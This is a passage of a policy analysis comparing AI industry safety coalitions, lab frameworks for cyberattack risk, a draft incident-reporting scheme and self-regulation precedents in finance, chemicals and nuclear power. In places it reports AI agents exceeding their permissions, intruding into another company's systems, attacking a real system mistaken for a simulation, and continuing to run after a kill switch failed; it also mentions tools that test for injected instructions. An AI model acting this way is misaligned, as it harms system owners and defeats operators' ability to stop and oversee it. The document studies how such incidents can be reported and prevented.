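Google and OpenAI did join the Appia Foundation, another body that the Linux Foundation hosts. Announced on 17 June 2026, Appia is to write specifications for checking whether AI systems meet existing international standards (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its 13 initial members were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens, Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Ericsson, Arm, Mastercard, Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI. Appia invites other organisations to join.

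Many of these companies build AI into other products or sell assurance about it. Siemens and Schneider Electric make industrial equipment, Mastercard processes payments, and Nemko tests products. Armilla, which works on insurance for AI, said that shared criteria would help underwriters price AI risk. OpenAI had a different interest in Appia, which its vice president of global affairs, Ann O'Leary, said could turn "emerging frontier AI practices" into technical standards. OpenAI was already backing Appia, an industry standards body, three months before it confirmed that it was planning another.

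Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are members of Appia, but Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta were not among its 13 initial members. The companies are not divided by whether their models are open or closed.

The three labs also have no general objection to working with the Linux Foundation, which now hosts Nvidia's alliance. In March 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, together with Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and GitHub, gave $12.5 million through the foundation for the security of open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). The labs' absence from the alliance probably has more to do with its position on open weights, or with its founder, than with its tools.

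Google and other companies launched an older group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), in 2024, and Google contributed its own framework for assessing AI risks. OASIS Open, a consortium that publishes technical standards, hosts it. Sponsors pay for a role in governing the project, and outsiders can contribute to the technical work. *CoSAI*, an unsigned profile, lists ten premier sponsors: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and PayPal. Meta joined only in February 2026. If the profile is right, the companies that later divided between SAFA and Nvidia's alliance were already sponsoring the same work on secure AI, and nobody has reported that any of them left. CoSAI is separate from the similarly named CSAI Foundation, which the Cloud Security Alliance created in March 2026.

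IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI research and open models. Its more than 50 founding members included universities and government agencies as well as Hugging Face, Intel, Dell and the Linux Foundation. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia were not among them. The alliance organised around open models two and a half years before Nvidia did.

Companies and academics founded MLCommons in 2020, building on a shared test of how fast computers train AI models. Google, Nvidia, Intel and Facebook (now Meta) had seats on its founding board. Companies pay to join, and academics also take part. MLCommons has since added tests of whether chatbots give harmful answers. Direct competitors have agreed on tests there for years, although they have much less to argue about with a speed test than with a rule that could delay a launch.

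### The membership table

The table shows whether each company was listed as a member or signatory on the date at the top of the column. "No" means only that the company was not listed that day. It may have refused, never been asked, or still be waiting.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum (May 2024) | SAFA (planned; 24 September 2026) | Open Secure AI Alliance (25 October 2026) | Appia Foundation (17 June 2026) | White House Accord (29 September 2026) |
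|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | Founder | Planning it | No | Yes | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | Founder | Planning it | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Anthropic** | Founder | Planning it | No | No | Yes |
| **Meta** | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| **xAI/SpaceX** | No | No | Yes, from launch | No | Yes |
| **Microsoft** | Founder | No | Yes, from launch | Yes | No |
| **Amazon** | Yes | No | Yes, joined after launch | No | No |
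| **Nvidia** | No | No | Founder | No | Yes |
| **Mistral** | No | No | Yes, by 29 July | No | No |
| **Cohere** | No | No | Yes, joined after launch | No | No |
| **Hugging Face** | No | No | Yes, from launch | No | No |

The clearest division is between SAFA and Nvidia's alliance, which have no company in common. If the alliance's seven members in this table had been drawn at random from the eleven companies, all three of SAFA's planners would have been left out only about 2 per cent of the time. The eleven are well-known companies, not a random sample, but the split does seem to need an explanation.

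The coalitions in the other columns don't follow this division. The Accord brings together the three labs and two of the alliance's members. Microsoft belongs to the Forum, the alliance and Appia, and has endorsed the proposal from which SAFA grew. A company could belong to both the alliance and SAFA without contradicting itself, because the alliance is for sharing defensive tools, while SAFA would set standards for testing models.

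### Why the companies divided

Disagreement about open weights only partly explains which companies joined which coalition. If it were the whole explanation, the companies that keep their weights secret would be planning SAFA and the ones that publish them would be in the alliance. Anthropic, Mistral and Hugging Face fit that pattern well. SpaceXAI more or less fits, since it has published the code of its coding agent and says it plans to release the weights of its Grok models. But Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere all sell access to closed models, and Nvidia's founding statement says the world needs both kinds. Meta fits worst, because it has published open-weight models and signed the letter but isn't in the alliance. Google and OpenAI have released some open weights too, so the companies differ in how much they release and when, which makes them harder to divide into two camps.

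Axios preferred a commercial explanation. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so a cheap or free model brings it customers and leaves them with more money for hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from models that only they can supply, and a good free substitute pushes their prices down. Both were preparing to go public, which made their profit margins especially important. If this explanation is right, we would expect sellers of chips, servers and cloud services to join the alliance, and Nvidia, Dell, Intel, Microsoft and Amazon did.

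It also explains why most of the alliance's other members, which don't compete with the labs, joined. Salesforce, CrowdStrike and SAP buy models or run free ones for their own products, and buyers usually want as many suppliers as possible.

Google does not fit this pattern. It has one of the largest cloud businesses in the world and designs its own AI chips, so it should have reasons similar to Amazon's for wanting many models to run. But it helped plan SAFA and stayed out of the alliance. Mistral and Cohere also fit poorly, because both sell models. Their customers often want to run models on their own machines, though, which gives both companies a commercial reason to defend an option the largest labs rarely offer.

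Perhaps companies choose a coalition according to whether they are ahead. A company with one of the best models can handle a demanding test and gains something if competitors must wait for approval, while a follower has fewer staff to handle the test and more to lose from a delay. If so, SAFA should attract the leaders, and the alliance should attract the other model builders. The three labs fit this pattern, as do Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI. Cohere's chief executive called the three labs a "cartel", a complaint that fits his company's position as a follower.

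This reasoning has a gap, because Hassabis's proposal exempted models below a threshold. A follower would have little to fear unless it expected to cross the threshold soon or expected the leaders to lower it. Microsoft doesn't fit the reasoning either, since it backed Hassabis's plan even though its own models are not among the leaders. Its large investment in OpenAI may explain why it doesn't behave like an ordinary follower.

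The companies may also disagree about catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks a future model could help build a biological weapon will want to test it before release, and will worry most about models that nobody can withdraw afterward. Those who think such dangers are remote, or come mainly from a few companies controlling the technology, will prefer to spread the models widely. Anthropic fits this explanation best, since its chief executive has argued against irrevocable release for some time and the company did not sign the letter when Google and OpenAI did.

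Google is less consistent. It signed a letter supporting open weights less than two weeks after Hassabis warned about dangerous capabilities in open models. The two positions are compatible, since his plan would test open models without banning them, but one would not expect a company that prioritized this danger to sign the letter.

Musk is the hardest case to explain. He has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, and in September he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. By then his company was a founding member of the alliance and had announced plans to release Grok's weights. He may think that exclusive control of powerful AI by a few companies is more dangerous than the spread of the models. That would be coherent, but if a belief in catastrophic risk can lead a company into either camp, it doesn't help much in predicting which one a company will join.

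Public statements don't show how much the beliefs matter, because most of them also suit the company that makes them. Anthropic sells closed models and warns about open ones, while Nvidia sells chips for running models and warns about closed ones. Both could be sincere. A position that hurt a company's business would be more informative, such as Nvidia supporting limits on the most capable open-weight models. OpenAI's signature on the letter is the closest example, but OpenAI gave up almost nothing by signing.

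The commercial explanation works best when it also considers how advanced each company's own models are. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud services and design AI chips, but only Google has its own frontier model, and only Google is planning SAFA. Companies whose own models are among the best seem to choose SAFA, while those that sell less advanced models, or make their money from products and services for other companies' models, seem to choose the alliance. This fits ten of the eleven companies in the table. A close fit is expected, because the explanation has two adjustable parts and somebody devised it after seeing the lists, so it deserves only moderate confidence. A better test will come when SAFA opens its membership. If Microsoft or Amazon joins while its own models still trail, that would count against the explanation.

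None of these explanations accounts for Meta, the eleventh company. It has released open weights, its models trail the leaders, and Zuckerberg reportedly helped stall the draft order on a new regulator, so it appeared to have good reason to join Nvidia's alliance. His opposition to industry-wide safety standards explains why Meta would avoid SAFA, but not why it would sponsor CoSAI in February and then stay out of a similar group in July. One guess is that Meta, which has its own chips and data centres, may not want Nvidia, its supplier, to speak for it in Washington.

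## What would the competing efforts require of developers?

SAFA's planned standards would apply mainly to companies that build frontier models, and mainly before release. The Open Secure AI Alliance has so far produced software for organisations that run AI agents, along with a draft procedure for reporting incidents. The Appia Foundation plans to write criteria for assessors. The clearest overlap is in incident reporting, which both SAFA and the alliance want to cover.

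### What SAFA would do

Reports from late September 2026 say that SAFA would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the labs' voluntary commitments into standards, and set qualifications for auditors. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, the body would focus on concrete testing and auditing and give little attention to general ethical principles. Nobody has published a draft standard, so the best clues to SAFA's likely requirements come from other work on the same subjects.

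The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside assessments that confirm a developer's own work, by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods, from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders check a safety claim using their own methods. Under a rule on cyberattacks, an assessor confirming the developer's work would rerun its hacking exercises and check the scores, while one assessing robustness would use different exercises and might get a worse result. If a standard required only confirmation, assessments would be cheaper and faster, but they would miss cases where the developer chose the wrong exercises.

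The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish testing on time. SAFA would have the same problem unless its standard required developers to wait for late results before launching.

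The hard part of incident reporting is deciding which incidents count. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes formal incident reports from the voluntary, often informal information sharing its members already do. A formal duty requires a definition of a reportable incident, which takes time to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents must be reported.

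The number of incidents makes it hard to decide which ones developers should have to report. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. SAFA's staff could not read full reports on that many incidents, but if SAFA required reports only when somebody suffered damage, it would miss most of the early warnings.

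California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already imposes some of these duties. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to METR. It also requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, California enforces whatever a lab has promised, so a lab that promises less has less to violate. SAFA could add a common standard that sets a minimum for all three labs. If each lab wrote that minimum into its own framework, California could enforce it. SAFA would not need the power to issue fines, but it would depend on the labs keeping the wording in their frameworks.

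*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out the work that auditors would need to be qualified to do. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous checking of a developer's claims and practices by a third party with secure access to confidential information. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that should hold up even against deception. A firm that can review documents for a month may be unable to do the continuous work, so a buyer would learn very little from a single certificate for "AI auditors". SAFA would have to certify auditors for particular levels or particular risks. A separate difficulty is whether an auditor paid by the lab can be independent.

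### What SAFA has not decided

As of 24 September 2026, the working group was still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself. With its own testing staff, SAFA could apply the same methods to every lab and keep its exercises secret. But it would need a great deal of computing power and access to unreleased models, and it would be grading models against standards it had written for the companies that fund it. Outside testing firms would compete for the labs' business, which would give them a reason to be lenient.

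According to Fladgate, Musk has suggested another arrangement, in which competing labs test one another's models before release. The labs have the expertise and the computers to do this, but each would get an early look at a competitor's product and would gain from finding a reason to delay it. Their tests would be most useful as additional evidence for a decision that somebody else makes.

It is also unclear where SAFA will draw the line for "frontier", though the line will probably leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers in particular would have little part in writing the standards.

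Which companies are covered depends on whether the threshold is relative or fixed. A relative threshold covers the few most capable models at any time, so a company that stays a year behind remains exempt even after its models can do everything that made last year's leaders dangerous. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to break into a certain kind of network, covers more companies every year as techniques spread. California's SB 53 also uses a fixed threshold, but bases it on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

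For cyberattacks, a fixed capability threshold makes more sense, because a bank's defences do not improve when a better model appears elsewhere. A fixed threshold would also make the complaint about participation more serious, because two years from now Meta and the open-model developers could be subject to standards that three competitors wrote before anyone else had a vote.

### How the labs' own rules differ on cyberattacks

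SAFA would have three safety frameworks to start from: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They handle cyberattacks quite differently. The table compares the versions dated in its top row.

| | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) | Anthropic (version 3, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
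| **Threshold** | "High" if the model can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities; "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold for cyberattacks |
| **Test** | Automated tests, with deeper expert examination where needed | "Early warning" tests, with an alert level below the threshold | The company runs cyber tests, but the policy sets no pass mark |
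| **Required safeguards** | At High, protection against misuse and theft before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Protection against theft and, before general release, a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable | A cyber score alone triggers none |
| **Who decides** | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight by a board committee | An internal governance body | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

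Suppose a model can break into a well-defended company network from start to finish, as skilled criminals already can. Under OpenAI's wording, the model counts as High because it has this capability. Google's threshold depends on how much harm the model adds, so Google's evaluators would have to consider who would use it and what those people could have done without it. They might reach the same conclusion as OpenAI, or decide that the model was still short of the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the result triggers no specific duty, though the company can still choose to restrict the model.

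OpenAI's approach is probably the better basis for a shared test, because two evaluators are more likely to agree on whether a break-in succeeded than on how much extra harm it implies. But Google's question about added harm is closer to what the public cares about, and testing capability alone can lead to restrictions on a model that gives attackers nothing new. SAFA could use a capability test to decide which models need attention, and an estimate of added harm to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

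OpenAI and Google also made allowance for competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Google wrote in its framework that its safeguards achieve their full value only if other developers adopt similar ones. A common standard would reduce the need for such clauses among SAFA's members. It would not apply to companies outside SAFA, and a lab that wanted to keep its escape clause could cite any of them as a reason.

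In every version the final decision stays inside the company. SAFA could leave the decision there and require only that the lab publish its reasons, or it could let an outside auditor say that the lab has not met the standard. Even if the auditor could not stop a release, its public refusal to sign would be awkward for a company whose customers had asked for a certificate.

Older standards could fill other gaps. In October 2025 Marta Ziosi, who also co-wrote the interview study on international AI standards, and her colleagues compared labs' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. The two kinds of document were written for different purposes. ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, advises an organisation to set criteria for how much risk it will accept, consult those with a stake in the decision, treat the risks it finds, and keep reviewing the result. It is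 meant to suit organisations as different as hospitals and banks, so it doesn't specify what score on a hacking test should concern an AI lab.

The lab frameworks are much more specific about the technology. They set out what happens if a model reaches a given capability, but generally not what probability of catastrophe the company would tolerate. People outside the company have little formal say in setting the thresholds. If SAFA merely combined the three frameworks, its standard would have the same gaps. ISO 31000 would not close them on its own either, because it lets each organisation choose its own criteria. Someone would still have to quantify acceptable risk, which no lab has been keen to do.

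### What the alliance has released

The alliance says on its website that much of the discussion of AI safety has focused on the model alone, while security depends on everything around it. This includes the *harness*, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions, as well as the agent's permissions, its logs, and the means of stopping it. The same model can be fairly harmless in a chat window and dangerous when it has the passwords to a company's servers.

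Most of what members have released deals with those surroundings. In early August, Nvidia published a long list of contributions. Some are tools for testing systems before anyone uses them. Nvidia's Garak, for example, checks whether a model leaks data or follows malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads, and Microsoft's RAMPART turns past incidents into tests that run again whenever the software changes. Other tools limit agents while they run. For example, Nvidia's OpenShell restricts what an agent can see and do, and Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing permissions.

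Uber released parts of a system that reconstructs what an agent did, from the original request through its reasoning and tool use to the outcome. Uber uses the system on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Mistral contributed an open-weight model that classifies unsafe content.

The list somewhat overstates what the alliance itself has achieved. Amazon made Cedar public in 2023 and Microsoft released PyRIT, another testing tool on the list, in 2024, so members would presumably have published some of this anyway. Some of the results are also companies' own claims. CrowdStrike, for instance, reports 96 per cent accuracy in internal testing for a model that writes search queries for security investigators. Still, anyone can download and check the open tools, whereas SAFA had nothing comparable to offer as of early December.

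None of these tools requires a developer to do anything. Red Hat's asago, for example, takes an organisation's requirements, including ones drawn from NIST or the EU's AI Act, and turns them into limits on what an agent may do while it runs, but someone has to write those requirements first. If SAFA published a standard for AI agents, a company could use asago to apply it.

### The alliance's draft rules on incidents

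The exception is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), not to be confused with SAFA. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on 4 August. As of early September, it was the alliance's only request for comments.

SAFE would require its members to report any incident in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that members would report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions it held.

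Under the draft, members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data and four business days to send the exchange a first report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios reports that they would also have to publish preliminary findings within 30 days, subject to legal and security limits, and explain what they had fixed within 90 days. Developers would have to report incidents regardless of intent, even if an agent had attacked a real system after mistaking it for a simulation.

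The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly have qualified for reporting, but OpenAI is not in the alliance and would not have had to report it. Anthropic is not a member either, and Cybersecurity Dive said it was therefore unclear how widely the AI industry would adopt SAFE.

SAFE takes as its model NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly, which persuades people to use the system. SAFE offers no such protection, so a company that filed a frank report could be creating evidence for a lawsuit against itself. An Nvidia security executive told Axios in August that there had been "very little pushback", but no company had yet had to file a report.

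The aviation comparison also combines two separate systems. NASA's scheme mostly collects reports of near misses and errors, while a different government agency investigates crashes and can demand the flight recorder. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder, and the harness may well hold a similarly detailed record, but SAFE would get that record only if the company chose to hand it over.

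The case for collecting near misses is still strong. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Infosecurity Magazine that existing systems for disclosing software flaws do not suit agents, because there may be no flaw to patch when an agent misuses its access. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news. Under SAFE, other companies running similar agents could learn from the attempt. The exchange might also publish tests, detection rules and sample configurations based on the reports.

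### Is the alliance a rival to SAFA?

The two efforts could conflict on incident reporting. A company that belonged to both SAFA and SAFE might have to apply two definitions of an incident and meet two sets of deadlines. SAFA could easily avoid this by adopting SAFE's reporting form and adding the questions that matter for frontier models. The Linux Foundation says SAFE should treat open and proprietary systems alike and keep any single vendor from controlling its findings. The draft therefore gives SAFA little reason to refuse, though pride in writing its own form might be a bigger obstacle.

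The two efforts overlap much less elsewhere. The alliance has proposed no capability threshold, no test that a model must pass before release and no qualification for auditors. SAFA is not reported to be planning any defensive software. They would also address mostly different dangers. The alliance's tools help an operator keep an agent under control, but they can't restrain an attacker, who won't install them. Tests before release could keep some dangerous models from attackers, but they do little for a company whose ordinary agent has too many permissions.

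The alliance could still become a standards body. On its website, it invites members to work on shared standards with OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's group for open-source security, and tests can become standards without a vote if enough companies use them. GitLab says its aim is not to treat open and closed models as opposites, and some other members would probably be just as willing to work with SAFA.

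For now, the alliance competes with SAFA mainly for political attention. Nvidia has been open about wanting to influence new laws, and the alliance offers legislators a different view, that wide access to good defences makes AI safe. A government that accepts this view might pay for defensive tools and see less need for mandatory tests. It could do both, but legislators have limited time, and free software is easier to support than a rule that could delay an American product.

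Appia is closer to SAFA's work on auditors, although it had no finished criteria when its founders announced it. A management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, but two assessors could disagree about what evidence is good enough. Appia's specifications could settle such disagreements for ordinary business uses of AI. They could help with frontier models only if an international standard contained suitable requirements, or if OpenAI got its own practices included.

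### A rule that open models cannot follow

The wording of a standard can decide which companies are able to meet it. For example, a rule might require developers to monitor how people use their models and withdraw any that prove dangerous. Companies that backed the Paris call in November 2026 have already made a similar public promise to shut down their systems when things go wrong, BetaKit reports. They include Mistral, which publishes open-weight models.

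A closed developer can comply because every request passes through computers that it or its partners control. It links requests to accounts, runs software that flags suspicious requests, and has staff review the worst. When it finds a group using the model to attack hospitals, it can close the group's accounts and tighten the filters. If that isn't enough, it can stop offering the model and tell the cloud companies that resell it to do the same.

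This is difficult. Some business customers have contracts that prevent the developer from keeping their data, so the logs may be incomplete. Withdrawing a model also breaks the products that customers have built on it, which gives the developer a reason to delay. The controls can also fail. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch did not work in an incident on 20 September, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it manually. A good rule would require the developer to practise a shutdown.

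An open-weight developer can do almost none of this once people have downloaded the model. It can monitor a version it hosts, remove the files from its website and forbid harmful use in the licence, but an attacker with a copy needs no account and will ignore the licence. Mistral can therefore keep the Paris promise for its own service, but not for copies on other people's machines.

The last decision the developer fully controls is whether to publish. Meta accepted this in principle in February 2025, when it acknowledged in its safety framework that some models might be too dangerous to release, as the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) noted. A rule could also require cloud companies that run open models for customers to do the monitoring. That would cover many users, but an attacker with enough hardware could avoid it.

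The monitoring rule is a design standard, like one that requires water pipes to be copper. A performance standard would instead limit how much the model can help an attacker.

Suppose novices with ordinary tools break into a test network in 4 attempts out of 100, and the standard allows a model to raise this to 10. With an unprotected model, they succeed 30 times. A closed developer adds filters and monitoring, which bring the number down to 7, and passes. An open-weight developer with an equally capable model can't count those protections, because an attacker can remove them. The evaluator has to test the model as an attacker would have it, with the filters off and after some further training. The novices then succeed 30 or more times, and the model fails.

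The open-weight developer can still release a less capable model, or try to remove the dangerous skills before publishing the weights. Cyberattack skills are difficult to remove, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same ability whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. But an open model that scores 9 when an attacker uses it passes without any monitoring. The rule about monitoring and withdrawal would have made that model impossible to publish, even though it added little danger.

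So the performance standard is fairer to open models, but it still affects the two kinds of release differently. A closed model passes only while its protections keep working, so somebody has to repeat the test. An open model's score can also get worse, and if better hacking tools raise it from 9 to 20 two years later, nobody can take the copies back. A careful standard would therefore require a lower score from open-weight models at release, perhaps 6 instead of 10, to allow for better tools. Open-model developers would probably object to that margin, and its size would depend on a forecast of how quickly attackers improve.

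## Can industry regulate itself without a government above it?

A limit on how much a model may help attackers achieves little if a developer can release a model that exceeds it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly modeled SAFA on FINRA, which can fine US brokers or expel them from the business. But FINRA gets those powers from a federal law and uses them under a federal agency's oversight, and the reported plan for SAFA includes no such law or oversight.

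### How FINRA works

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges to police their own members, with a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Many brokers traded directly with one another, outside the reach of the exchanges' rules. The Maloney Act (1938) let these brokers form associations to regulate themselves, and required each association to give its members fair representation in adopting rules and choosing officers. One such association, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered with the SEC in 1939 and became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm.

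Joining the association was optional at first, but staying out was expensive because members could deny non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public. Compulsory membership would be dangerous if existing members could keep out a new competitor, so the section of the U.S. Code on *Registered securities associations* sets conditions for registering such a body. Among other things, the association must let any registered broker join, with exceptions for matters such as a bad disciplinary record. It must also be able to enforce the law and its own rules against its members, a requirement that has no counterpart for AI.

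When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a draft with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. A disputed rule can take 240 days from publication. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's existing rules, a statutory power that *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) quotes.

FINRA examines brokers to see whether they follow its rules and federal securities law. If its examiners find that a firm has been selling risky bonds to pensioners as safe investments, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a complaint, and a hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a higher panel inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. An expelled firm can hardly do business with the public.

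Brokers fund FINRA through fees on their revenue, trades and staff registrations, but formally they don't control its board. The board has 22 seats, 11 for the public, 10 for the industry and one for FINRA's chief executive. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, part of its by-laws, requires public governors to outnumber industry ones. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, but can have other ties to finance. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts* (2017) reported a claim that six of 13 current and recent public governors appeared to have conflicts, among them the co-chief executive of the world's largest hedge fund. The claim came from lawyers who represent investors against brokers, so they had a motive to look for conflicts, but a hedge fund executive is still an odd choice to represent the public.

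In November 2024, a federal appeals court concluded in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. The court was deciding only on a preliminary injunction, so it did not settle whether FINRA's structure is constitutional. Its reasoning matters beyond finance. Congress may enlist a private body to help regulate, but a public official has to make the final decision, and a review does little good if it comes after the firm has closed.

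The ruling continued a long trend toward closer government oversight. Congress gave the SEC wider powers over self-regulators in 1975, after gaps in their work had become clear, and the agency has since become much more involved in FINRA's rules and decisions. The Cato Institute calls this the "federalization" of self-regulation. FINRA's history isn't very encouraging for the three labs if they want a body that stays private.

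### SAFA beside FINRA

The table compares FINRA with SAFA as journalists had described it by early December 2026.

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Basis in law** | Federal statute | Absent |
| **Compulsory membership** | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Absent; terms for voluntary members undecided |
| **Rules for members** | Yes | Present in the plan, covering tests, incident reports and auditors |
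| **Public approval of the rules** | SEC | Absent |
| **Inspection** | FINRA's own examiners | Undecided; SAFA would certify auditors and might also test models |
| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Undecided |
| **Appeal to a public authority** | SEC, then a federal court | Absent |
| **Funding by members** | Yes | Undecided, though Hassabis expected industry to pay most of the cost |
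| **More public than industry governors on the board** | Yes | Undecided |

The founders could use a contract to settle everything marked "undecided". They could agree to admit inspectors, pay fines and accept a board whose majority has no ties to them. They would need a government to supply the absent features.

Suppose a lab's new model fails SAFA's test three weeks before launch, and its contract provides for a fine. The lab can pay the fine, fight it in court, or resign and release the model. Resigning would be embarrassing, and the lab might lose customers who ask for a certificate. This could be enough to make a lab delay a minor product, but probably not one worth billions of dollars. A broker, by contrast, cannot resign and keep dealing with the public.

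A public authority can also correct a self-regulator's mistakes. The SEC can tighten a FINRA rule that is too lenient and reverse an unfair penalty. If SAFA's members agreed on an easy test, nobody could make them write a harder one.

The *Alpine* ruling doesn't restrict SAFA for now, because the constitutional limit applies to private bodies that exercise government power. A private club can expel a member without outside approval, mostly because expulsion does so little damage. If Congress later made SAFA's certificate a condition of release, SAFA would become powerful and would need a federal agency to review its most serious decisions.

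The supervising agency need not be the SEC. The plan under White House review in July, before the draft executive order stalled, reportedly gave the SEC that role. Fortune described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. Fortune's description seems too narrow, since Thomas lists supervised self-regulators for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

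### Chemicals: codes without penalties

The chemical industry tried something closer to the reported SAFA plan. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned opinion against the whole industry. A few years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, created Responsible Care, a set of codes covering areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Every member had to adopt the codes, but the association relied on members' own progress reports and did not punish those that made no progress.

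King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members had become cleaner. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register where plants must report the harmful chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size and industry. This showed how clean each firm was relative to its peers and how quickly that was changing.

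Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, polluted more than comparable firms and improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some firms will benefit from a program's reputation without doing the work it requires.

Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, and heavily polluting companies with well-known names had the most to gain from membership. The study therefore does not prove that the program slowed members' improvement, but its results make it hard to believe that the codes sped up that improvement by much.

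The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied the programme and also found that it failed to cut pollution, but that members had fewer accidents. One explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine pollution. If the same holds for AI, a body like SAFA should be better at preventing the theft of a lab's models, which would hurt the lab, than at preventing a stranger from using one to attack a hospital.

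The trade association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s. If the reports are right, SAFA would use certified auditors early on, an advantage over the programme that King and Lenox studied. An auditor can establish that a lab has broken a rule, but somebody still has to act on that finding.

### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors who did not compete

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* that they did so because every utility now believed another bad accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

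INPO sent teams to each plant for about two weeks. They included engineers on loan from other utilities, who knew what a well-run control room looked like and could tell when the staff were performing for the inspectors. INPO then graded the plant. It kept the grades from the public but disclosed them at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the people whose companies he was endangering. A bad grade also cost a utility money, because the industry's mutual insurer took INPO's assessments into account.

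Even this did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner changed little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO followed with a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees treats the regulator as essential to INPO's success, since a utility that ignored its peers knew that it could close its reactor.

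Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the 1980s, and plants ran better by several other measures. The regulator tightened its own rules in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused.

### Do the frontier labs meet the conditions?

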